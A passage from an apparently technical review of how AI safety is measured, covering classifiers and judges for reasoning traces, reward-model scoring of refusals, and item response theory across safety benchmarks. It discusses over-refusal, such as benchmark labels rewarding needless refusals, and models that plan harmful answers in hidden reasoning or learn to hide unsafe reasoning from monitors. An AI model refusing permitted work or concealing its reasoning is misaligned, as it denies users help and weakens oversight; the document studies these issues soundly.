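|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Llama Guard 4 | 45.3% | 23.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | WildGuard | 53.9% | 21.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Grok-3 | Llama Guard 4 | 44.7% | 29.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Grok-3 | WildGuard | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | Four open models | Llama Guard 4 | 62.9% | 50.7% |
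| Wu and colleagues | Four open models | WildGuard | 69.9% | 59.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Four open models | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 86.1% | 84.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Four open models | Mean of 18 | 70.5% | 66.3% |

These figures are weak compared with those of a scorer that calls every trace unsafe. In *TRACE*, where 46% of the traces are unsafe, such a scorer would have an F1 of 63%, and the average classifier barely beats that. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, where about half the traces are unsafe, it would get about 67%, and none of the six tools reaches that on traces. Tools such as Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard fall short mainly because they miss unsafe text, and F1 does not count the safe text they correctly let through. The best classifier in *TRACE*, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, is much closer to being usable. It missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe ones. For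 answers, the rates were 10.6% and 14.8%.

Some of the gap between answers and traces in *TRACE* may come from its design. Three large language models set the reference labels by majority vote, and they were given the prompt, the trace and the answer. The classifiers were given only the prompt and the text they had to label. A classifier could therefore be marked wrong on a trace whose label depended partly on an answer it was not given. People relabelled 1,000 of the sets, and their labels had a kappa of 0.84 with the benchmark's, but that figure pools all the labels, so the labels for traces could be less reliable than those for answers.

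Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the trace. WildGuard had an F1 of 55.7% on traces from the Qwen models and 66.8% on traces from the Gemma models, while the larger ShieldGemma had 62.7% and 53.1%. The share of unsafe traces may differ between the two families, which would affect F1, but it could not easily explain why WildGuard did better on the Gemma traces and ShieldGemma did better on the Qwen traces.

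*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns one of 16 labels to each of the 56,931 sentences in 1,018 reasoning traces that an earlier data set had marked as harmful or partly harmful. The labels describe a sentence's role in the trace. Some cover steps towards harm, such as dividing a harmful task into stages, and others cover caution or filler. The right label can depend on what comes later. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" is an acknowledgement of risk if the model then refuses, but "performative safety" if it goes on to help. A scorer that stops early or reads in small windows cannot distinguish these two cases.

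Detectors based on the models' internal activations had an F1 of roughly 70% to 85% when separating harmful sentences from safe ones. With all 16 labels, it fell to between 25% and 50%. Some decline was inevitable with so many more labels, and the detectors also had to label each sentence without the rest of the trace. A small Llama model that Kakkar and colleagues trained on their data reached 64%, so the distinctions are at least partly learnable.

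The labels are less certain than the size of the data set suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced most of them. People labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.80 among the annotators in two groups. Kakkar and colleagues support Claude's labels by showing that it used each label about as often as the people did, but this doesn't show that they agreed on individual sentences.

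Scoring a trace sentence by sentence also requires a way to combine the labels. Kakkar and colleagues compared two models' traces on seven prompts where the traces' overall grades differed. On two of the prompts, the trace with the milder grade had the larger share of harmful sentences (62.5% against 41.7% in one case). They interpret this as safe output hiding unsafe reasoning, but the overall grades appear to describe the traces rather than the outputs, so the result more likely shows that two ways of grading a trace can conflict. A trace with one usable set of instructions may be more dangerous than one with many vaguely harmful sentences.

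### Why judges appear to do better

The judges in *Chain of Risk* seem to score reasoning traces well. They gave exactly the same 1–5 grade as a human annotator 84.7% of the time on traces and 86.7% on answers, while pairs of annotators matched 80.9% and 84.3% of the time. These results do not contradict the weak performance of many classifiers, because the studies tested different scorers in different ways.

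The judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, are general models that can follow a rubric written for the task, and they used the same rubric as the annotators. Most of the classifiers learned a fixed policy from prompts and answers, but the researchers scored them against a different definition of harm. Li and colleagues, for instance, count a trace as unsafe if it hints at a harmful method, even without usable details. A classifier that ignores such hints may be correctly applying a narrower definition.

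Changing a judge's instructions can greatly change its performance. On traces from commercial models, GPT-4o had an F1 of 65.6% with the instructions for Llama Guard 3 and 80.2% with instructions that Li and colleagues wrote for traces. The same change raised Qwen2.5-72B's F1 from 74.0% to 82.5% but lowered Gemma 3's from 74.4% to 51.3%, so an evaluator has to test each combination of judge and instructions.

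The agreement figures in *Chain of Risk* are also inflated. The annotators graded only 80 texts, a mix of traces and answers, on all 20 principles. Many of the resulting 1,600 grades were probably easy, such as the grade for election interference on a question about drugs. Kappa for whether a text was unsafe on a given principle was 0.71 for traces and 0.74 for answers, a difference too small to interpret with so few texts. The study is reasonable evidence that a capable judge can apply a shared rubric to traces about as consistently as people do, but it is too small to give reliable error rates for any one model or type of harm.

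### Whether unsafe text in a trace counts as harm

*Chain of Risk* argues that a refusal no longer contains the risk if users can see the trace, or if a developer logs it or passes it to other software. The argument is strongest when users can see the trace, because a user who wanted the two methods in the smoke alarm example could copy them from it and ignore the refusal. Li and colleagues take a similar view and point out that many developers show traces to the public.

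If the developer hides the trace, the user never receives any methods it contains, so an evaluator interested in harm to users has good reason to score only the answer. If the developer shows a summary, the evaluator should score that, because it is what the user reads. A model may also need to consider what a request involves before it can recognize the danger. In one of the leaks in *Chain of Risk*, a user asked how to injure a child and make it look like an accident. The quoted reasoning includes a plan to explain why this is illegal and a possible harmless demonstration with props, but no usable method. Counting such text as harm would penalize the model for considering the request.

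Scoring hidden traces could also encourage developers to train models to write safer-looking traces. A model might then learn to leave out unsafe text without changing how it reaches its answers, and anyone monitoring the traces would lose a warning sign.

Hidden reasoning traces still matter if a benchmark is meant to measure the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. A model that plans a harmful answer in its trace and then refuses may comply on the next attempt. An evaluator could check this by sampling more answers to the same prompt. A benchmark should report unsafe reasoning and harmful answers separately, because a combined rate would mix evidence about future behaviour with harm that has already reached a user.

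### Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off

None of these four studies tests whether a scorer is equally accurate when the same model answers with and without reasoning. Comparing traces with answers cannot settle this, because their content differs.

A direct test of measurement invariance would give the same prompts to one model with its reasoning switched on and off, using the same system prompt and sampling settings and a token limit high enough for the model to finish its answers. People would label a random sample of final answers from each mode without knowing which mode produced them, and the evaluator would compare the scorer's true and false positive rates between modes. The reasoning traces would need labels only if the benchmark also scores them.

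Suppose people judge 5% of a model's answers harmful both with and without reasoning, and the scorer catches 90% of those. If it wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers without reasoning and 8% with reasoning, the measured attack success rate rises from 8.3% without reasoning to 12.1% with it.

Detecting that difference in false positive rates with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 550 harmless answers per mode. Detecting a fall in the true positive rate from 90% to 80% would take about 200 harmful ones. Several answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so more would be needed in practice. Well-trained models also produce few harmful answers. The evaluator could add jailbreaks or use a copy of the model with its refusals suppressed, as Wu and colleagues did, but the scorer might behave differently on those answers than on the model's ordinary failures.

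If the error rates differ, the scores from the two modes are not comparable, but the cause could be either the style of the answers or how difficult they are to label. Reasoning might lead a model to write partial, carefully limited answers more often, and these are harder to label than a plain refusal. Comparing error rates among answers that humans graded as equally harmful would help separate these explanations, as would experiments that change only the style of an answer.

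A simpler check uses a single set of answers that people have already labelled. The evaluator has the judge score each answer twice, once alone and once with its reasoning trace attached, and tells it to grade only the answer. Any consistent change in the verdicts must come from the trace. This would show whether the judge can ignore reasoning when asked to, but not whether reasoning had changed the wording of the answers.

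## What reward-model scores measure

Most reward models learn from preferences between responses, with no labels for harm. Their scores reflect whatever the raters were comparing, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a less harmful response. Comparisons alone also cannot establish the score at which a response counts as harmless.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rest on an assumption that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, call the Bradley–Terry model of preference. For a prompt *x*, the probability that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b* is

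P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *r* is the score. If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one response leads by 1, the probability that a rater prefers it is 73%, and if it leads by 3, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. In the padlock example, the reply scored 1.8, a curt one 0.6 and a fuller one 2.4. The reply therefore beats the curt one with a probability of 77% and the fuller one with a probability of 35%. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves both probabilities unchanged. The same holds for any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

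[r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

A trained reward model's scores have some overall level for each prompt, but the comparisons used to train it do not determine that level. Some of the systems tested in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) are language models trained directly on comparisons. The formula for such a model's implied score includes a term that depends only on the prompt. *RM-Bench* omits this term because it is the same for any two responses to a prompt, so it never affects which one scores higher.

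This is why the score has no natural zero and no fixed threshold can separate harmful responses from harmless ones. The best of several harmless replies to one prompt may score −2, while the least bad of several dangerous replies to another may score 5. Similarly, a lower average score on weapons prompts than on harassment prompts does not show that a model behaves worse on weapons.

c(x) does not affect the average score difference between two models if both answer the same prompts, because it cancels within each prompt. If some responses are missing, it no longer cancels. Suppose two models respond equally well to 100 prompts, and c(x) is 4 for half of them and 0 for the rest. If one model's responses to 10 of the prompts where c(x) is 4 are missing, perhaps because it ran out of tokens, its average score falls by 0.22 although none of its responses got worse.

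Even a valid difference in average score does not measure how harmful either model is. The difference can be zero whether both models refuse every request or both comply. A few prompts can also dominate the average. If one model scores 8 points higher on 10 prompts and 0.5 points lower on the other 90, its average is 0.35 points higher, even though the other model scored higher on 90 of the 100 prompts.

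### Adding a zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, found a way to give the score a meaningful zero. Their annotators compared responses for harmlessness separately from helpfulness, and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers used both kinds of data to train a cost model, in which a higher number means more harm. For each pair, the training loss is

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − Σ log σ(s × C)

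The sum runs over both responses, and *s* is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. Adding a constant to every cost for a prompt changes the second term but not the first. An unsafe response with a cost of +1 contributes 0.31 to the second term, while one with a cost of −1 contributes 1.31. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

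A tester can count the responses with a cost above zero, a count that would be meaningless with an ordinary reward model. The average cost is less useful because, like an average judge grade, it can hide a severe failure among many safe responses. The zero threshold is only as reliable as the safe and unsafe labels used to set it, and it would shift if labelers took a different view of whether safer-injection advice is harmful.

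### What the raters were asked

The first large set of harmlessness comparisons came from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, and the researchers treated the other response as preferred.

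An evasive answer does very well in this second comparison. "I can't help with that" contains nothing harmful, so a crowdworker looking for the more harmful response will nearly always choose the other response. A thoughtful reply that explains the danger and offers an alternative can at best tie with it. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the data taught models what to avoid but offered little guidance on how to respond well to a harmful request. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", a follow-up paper from Anthropic that year, reported that crowdworkers had often rewarded evasiveness.

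Later reward models learned from people's answers to other questions, such as which of two chatbot responses a website visitor preferred. These raters were not necessarily thinking about harm, so the resulting scores may not measure harmlessness, even if they look interchangeable with scores that do.

### Testing reward models on refusals

Researchers test a reward model by checking how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. The first widely used benchmark of this kind was RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024). Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench partly to find out whether a response's style could override its content in the scoring.

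The safety part of RM-Bench has 441 prompts. For the 284 harmful ones, the correct response is a refusal and the wrong one gives harmful information. For the 157 that only sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the correct response is a helpful answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. In a "hard" pair the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and in a "normal" pair the styles match. Random guessing would be right half the time.

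Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate overall of nearly 40 systems, was right on 97.2% of hard pairs with harmful prompts and 89.6% of those with harmless ones. On hard programming pairs its accuracy was only 30.7%, because it usually scored a well-presented wrong answer above the correct one. Style therefore affected its scores for code far more than those for refusals.

The two safety figures together are good evidence that this reward model takes the request into account, since a model that simply preferred refusals would have failed on the harmless prompts. StableLM 2 12B Chat, a language model that Liu and colleagues also used as a reward model, comes closer to simply preferring refusals. On normal pairs, it chose the refusal for 99.1% of harmful prompts but also for 61.8% of harmless ones.

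RM-Bench does not require reward models to grade two partial answers, which is much harder than telling a refusal from a guide to robbing a bank. The refusals came from GPT-4o and the harmful responses from a Llama model with its safeguards removed, so differences in the two models' writing may also have helped reward models tell the responses apart.

RM-Bench also shows how much the training comparisons matter. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models built from the same 13-billion-parameter model but trained on different preference data. The data sets were HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues; Nectar, which contains rankings by a language model; StackExchange, which is based on votes on a network of question-and-answer sites; and Chatbot Arena, which records visitors' choices between chatbots.

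| Training data | Harmful prompts, normal | Harmful prompts, hard | Harmless prompts, normal | Harmless prompts, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 90.1% | 88.3% | 67.3% | 44.0% |
| Nectar | 88.2% | 70.0% | 66.2% | 23.6% |
| StackExchange | 49.2% | 16.6% | 89.2% | 57.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 45.5% | 8.3% | 76.9% | 31.4% |

The reward model trained on Chatbot Arena did not favour refusals of harmful requests when the two responses matched in style. When the harmful response was longer or better formatted, the reward model scored it higher 92% of the time. The one trained on HH-RLHF almost always scored the refusal higher, but it also favoured a needless refusal on about a third of the harmless prompts, as one might expect from the crowdworkers' instructions. A benchmark that used these two reward models to score the same responses could easily rank a cautious model first under one and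 last under the other.

### Harder tests

RewardBench 2 offers one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly. Its 450 safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. GPT-4o judged the responses against rubrics for each type of request, and people then checked them. Malik and colleagues reported that the leading systems scored 88% to 97% on safety, compared with 35% to 66% on following precise instructions. Skywork's newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 96.7% on safety, and Claude Opus 4, acting as a judge, scored 89.5%.

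High scores on the safety items may be less impressive than they look. Malik and colleagues describe each item as having one response that does not comply and three that do, so a reward model that always favoured refusals could score close to 100%. The same model would score poorly on the harmless prompts in RM-Bench.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether better reward models select better answers. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven benchmarks and, for each of 113 reward models, kept the response it scored highest. The average performance of the selected responses correlated with the models' RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. The seven benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, instruction-following and general chat, so the result is not evidence that a high safety score leads to safer choices.

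*Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether a reward model's preference for the better response weakens when realistic disturbances alter the text. It compares the reward model's confidence before and after each kind of change, checks whether the drop is larger than chance would produce, and reports its size. Accuracy can hide such a drop. If a refusal's lead over a harmful answer shrinks from 4 points to 0.2, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly, but the difference between two language models' average scores could change considerably.

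### Wrong labels in the tests

All these accuracy figures depend on the benchmark correctly identifying the better response. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, checked this on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items and looked for items on which stronger models agreed with the official answer less often than weaker ones.

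They modelled the probability that a model of ability θ gives the official answer as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

In this formula, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, *c* is the probability for a very weak model, and *d* is the probability for an extremely strong one. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if the second version fitted better.

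This method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, given other models' arguments for and against the official answer, judged that answer wrong or debatable in 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the unflagged items. Of the safety items it analysed, the method flagged 4% in RewardBench, 5% in RM-Bench and 7% in RewardBench 2. RM-Bench repeats each prompt in several styles, so some of its flagged items repeat the same error.

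Land and Bikel then read the most suspicious items themselves. In the safety part of RewardBench, every wrong label they found favoured an unnecessary refusal. One user wanted help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The response labelled better declined, while the one labelled worse supplied a template and recommended consulting a lawyer. In RM-Bench, a user asked how to beat a spouse at checkers, and the response labelled better refused with a remark about sportsmanship. Such errors reward evasiveness, as the early harmlessness data did.

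The method is less convincing for safety than for mathematics. It assumes that stronger models are more likely to be right, but most of its items test other skills, and a model that is good at algebra is not necessarily better at judging when to refuse. Newer models also tend to be stronger, and developers have trained some of them to refuse less, so an item could look mislabelled because developers' policies have changed since the benchmark appeared. The fence and checkers examples are clear errors under almost any policy, but people need to decide the borderline cases.

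The audit also gives a reason to doubt one of the highest scores. On preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the labels in the flagged group, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel could not inspect the training data and do not treat the result as proof of either. If 7% of the labels were wrong, the 40-point gap in agreement would add 2.8 points to the model's score, enough to change its rank among the top safety scores.

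### What users like and what reward models prefer

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared reward models with users on five ways of responding to a request that might be harmful:

- a direct refusal, with no reason;
- a refusal that explains itself;
- a redirection, which declines but offers related information;
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and never mentions that it is holding anything back;
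- full compliance.

The study had 480 participants in the United States. Each person asked each of four chatbots two questions, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive, for a total of 3,840 judgments. The questions were neutral, so only the assigned motive made them suspect. One question asked for interesting experiments with household chemicals, and the assigned motive was either to teach a science lesson or to create dangerous reactions. GPT-4o had written all the responses in advance. Each person received full compliance on four questions and a different type of refusal on each of the other four, with partial compliance counted as a refusal.

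Participants rated every response on seven-point scales. The table gives the average difference from full compliance.

| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with explanation | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

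Participants liked full compliance best and partial compliance second, even when they had a malicious motive. In Zheng and colleagues' regression, participants with malicious motives rated full compliance about 0.6 points more ethically appropriate than partial compliance and 1.7 points more appropriate than a direct refusal.

The paper also concludes that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless motives, but its coefficients, added together, predict satisfaction with a direct refusal about 0.7 points higher when the motive was malicious. The confusion arises because the regression includes a variable for whether the chatbot refused the right requests. The motive and the type of response already determine that variable, so the coefficients cannot be interpreted one at a time.

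Zheng and colleagues next scored the same five types of response with six models they call reward models, though one is GPT-4o acting as a judge. They used their own 45 neutral questions and 440 from CASE-Bench, a collection of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in context. They tested three versions of each question: alone, with a harmless motive, and with a malicious motive.

The reward models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, even though it was the refusal users liked most. Several put direct refusal first when the motive was malicious, although users liked it least. Rankings also differed between reward models. On the CASE-Bench questions, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower.

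On the neutral questions, most reward models gave higher scores to full or partial compliance when the motive was harmless, but to direct or explained refusals when it was malicious. This reversal is meaningful because each ranking compares responses to the same prompt. A general fall in scores after the researchers added a malicious motive would not be meaningful, because the motive is part of the prompt and c(x) could account for the whole change. Zheng and colleagues standardized each reward model's scores to put them on a common scale, but this does not remove differences between prompts.

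The paper argues that reward models undervalue partial compliance and so discourage developers from using it. They may undervalue it as a way to keep users satisfied, but users' ratings don't measure harmlessness either. Participants were playing a role and judged how well a response served them, while any harm from a malicious request would affect someone else. They also rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal with reasons, although partial compliance hides that the model is withholding information. A reward model that ranks such an answer low might be penalizing its vagueness, which would be reasonable.

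The researchers had also screened every response in the user study for harmful content, including the fully compliant ones. A scorer that measured only the harm in the text should therefore have given all five types nearly the same score. A test in RewardBench 2 could be adapted to check whether a scorer measures only harm. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and compares the spread of scores among correct answers with the gap between correct and incorrect ones. For harmlessness, a tester could collect several responses to each prompt that people agree are harmless, including refusals, explanations and safe overviews, and some that they agree are harmful. If scores differ more among the harmless responses than between the harmless and harmful ones, a difference between two models' average scores may reflect how the models decline rather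 than how much harm they do.

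## Whether safety benchmarks measure one trait or several

Rescoring or rewriting responses can expose faults in a single benchmark. Comparing the rankings of many models across benchmarks can help show whether the benchmarks measure the same trait. If two benchmarks both measure a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, they should rank models in much the same order. Psychologists call such agreement convergent evidence. A safety benchmark also shouldn't merely reproduce the ranking from a test of something else, such as general knowledge. Evidence that it doesn't is called discriminant evidence. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out both ideas in 1959 and warned that tests of different traits can agree just because they share a method.

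### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised the worry that safety benchmarks might mostly measure capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as the model's capability score. They then measured the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the models are in the same order on both and −1 means the order is reversed.

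MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular tests of "alignment" that grade how much people or a judge like a model's responses, correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62 respectively. The capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so by this measure the alignment tests were hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer trains a larger model, its "safety" score rises, and the developer presents the rise as progress on safety.

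A high correlation with capability scores does not prove that a safety benchmark measures capability. Developers with the money to train capable models may also spend more on safety training, in which case both scores would rise together for different reasons. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is valid, because a badly made test may not correlate with anything.

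### Item response theory

Correlations between total scores discard information about which prompts each model passed. Item response theory uses that information. In its most common form, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's level on the trait, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, *a* is its discrimination, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward-model formula. The formula is Land and Bikel's with *c* fixed at 0 and *d* at 1. A pass is whatever response the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal if the prompt is harmful.

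A model with θ = 0 has a probability of σ(−2), or 12%, of passing a prompt with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2. At θ = 1 the probability is 50%, and at θ = 2 it is 88%. If the discrimination *a* were only 0.5, the three probabilities would be 38%, 50% and 62%, and a pass would be only weak evidence of a high θ.

Software estimates θ, *a* and *b* together from a table of passes and failures. In this statistical model, the estimate of θ depends on the summed discrimination (*a*) of the prompts that a language model passed. Suppose two language models each pass one of two prompts, but the first passes the one with *a* = 2 and the second passes the one with *a* = 0.5. Their pass rates are equal, but the first gets a higher θ. The trait is therefore whatever the most discriminating prompts have in common, which may not be the attribute in the benchmark's name.

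The formula assumes that a single trait explains why models that pass one prompt tend to pass another. Researchers test this by adding a second trait score for each model, refitting the formula, and checking whether it predicts withheld answers better.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) report the largest study of this kind on safety. They ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts, then removed the prompts that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067. They fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, giving each model eight trait estimates. They then used only the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt to look for latent factors, unobserved dimensions that would account for the correlations among the eight estimates.

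Across eight benchmark-level estimates, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. A post about *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the 77% as variation "across all the items", which overstates how much the three factors explained.

There is strong evidence against a single factor but weaker evidence for exactly three. One common measure of fit reached its usual threshold at three factors, but another never reached its threshold. A test that compares the factors with random data kept three factors in one version and two in the other. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the prompts directly, two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

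They named their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness is the clearest. Trait estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, which means that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

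An average of refusal and over-refusal tests is hard to interpret. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones, and a model that refuses nothing would score the reverse, so both would average 50%. If the average includes several refusal tests and only one over-refusal test, as many suites do, a model can raise its average by refusing indiscriminately.

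Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and their confidence interval excludes a trade-off as strong as this one. The results could differ because the models in their sample were of uneven quality, or because many of those models complied with about 1% of toxic prompts or fewer, which leaves little variation to correlate. OR-Bench-Hard also concentrates on the harmless requests that are hardest for models to tell from harmful ones, so the trade-off may be real on such borderline requests and weak elsewhere.

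### Whether the factors follow the scorers

The names of the other two factors fit their benchmarks less well. AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, is grouped under "contextual harm", and Do-Not-Answer, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list as a test of refusal, is grouped under "truthfulness". Each of these factors rests on only two benchmarks. The authors call the names summaries of the correlation pattern and say in the post that they "eyeballed" the names.

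The way each benchmark was scored suggests another reading.

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | Judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal of harmful requests | Language model trained as a judge | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusal of harmful requests | Judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
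| AdvBench | Refusal of harmful requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal of harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |

The four benchmarks scored by a language-model judge share a factor. The two scored by phrase matching also share a factor, so "contextual harm" could partly reflect how often a model uses stock phrases. The remaining two benchmarks each use a different scorer, neither of which is a language-model judge or a list of phrases.

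The content of the prompts could also explain some of the grouping. A good answer to a loaded question often corrects its premise, which might help a model on both Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA. The refusal strictness and contextual harm factors also correlate at 0.65, so the judge and the phrase matcher give fairly similar results about which models refuse. But the study used each benchmark's own scorer, so it can't separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of the content. Rescoring the AdvBench responses with a judge would be an inexpensive test. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, "contextual harm" would be mainly an effect of the scoring.

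Truncation is another possible influence, because the researchers stopped every response at 1,024 tokens and their sample includes models that reason at length.

A second large study supports the suspicion about scorers. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and dropped eight because the models' scores barely differed or the answer format distorted the scores. For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tried to predict the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format.

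When the researchers sorted the benchmarks into three formats (multiple choice, exact matching of free text, and free text graded by a judge), a shared format predicted correlation about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When they used only two categories, judge-graded and everything else, the effect of concept disappeared. For instance, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judge-graded refusal benchmarks. The regression can't fully separate format from concept, because most of the judge-graded benchmarks in this group are probably refusal tests. Still, this is the effect Campbell and Fiske warned about, and it appears in a different set of models and benchmarks.

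### How well tests of the same concept agree

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same capability ranked models consistently, while benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero.

The item-level results show the same contrast. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers predicted withheld answers twice, once with a single trait for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. They compared the predictions by AUC, the probability that the fitted model predicts a higher chance of passing for a passed item than for a failed one.

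| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both on refusal | 0.021 |
| Both on over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

A larger gain means the two benchmarks have less in common. Refusal tests have more in common with each other than safety tests do on average, but less than capability tests do.

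The apparent split between refusal and over-refusal in the last row may be the same finding as that of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who put the two at opposite ends of one factor. The formula that Desai and colleagues used assumes that a higher trait level always raises the chance of a pass. It cannot represent a trait that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other, so it would need two traits even if a single tendency to refuse drove both scores. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason when they compared them with capability tests, but they do not mention doing so for over-refusal.

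Desai and colleagues suggest that safety concepts may have several parts and that a benchmark author can legitimately choose one of them, so they do not infer that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They compare this with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated. A doctor can still use the total, and under Kane's approach a combined safety score could similarly inform a release decision.

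### Tests that follow reasoning ability

Some benchmarks correlate more strongly with tests of a different concept than with other tests of the concept they are meant to measure. The best-documented case is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15.

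*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, reaches the same conclusion using a different method. Ai2 fitted a multi-trait item response theory model to the answers of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions. Six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning and ten tested safety, but the method had no information about which was which. The fit produced two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 interpreted as general reasoning and safety.

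The table gives the correlation of each benchmark's score with the two dimensions. The direction of a latent factor is arbitrary, and Ai2's safety dimension is higher for less safe models. Its signs are reversed here, so a positive number means that safer models score higher on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
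| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

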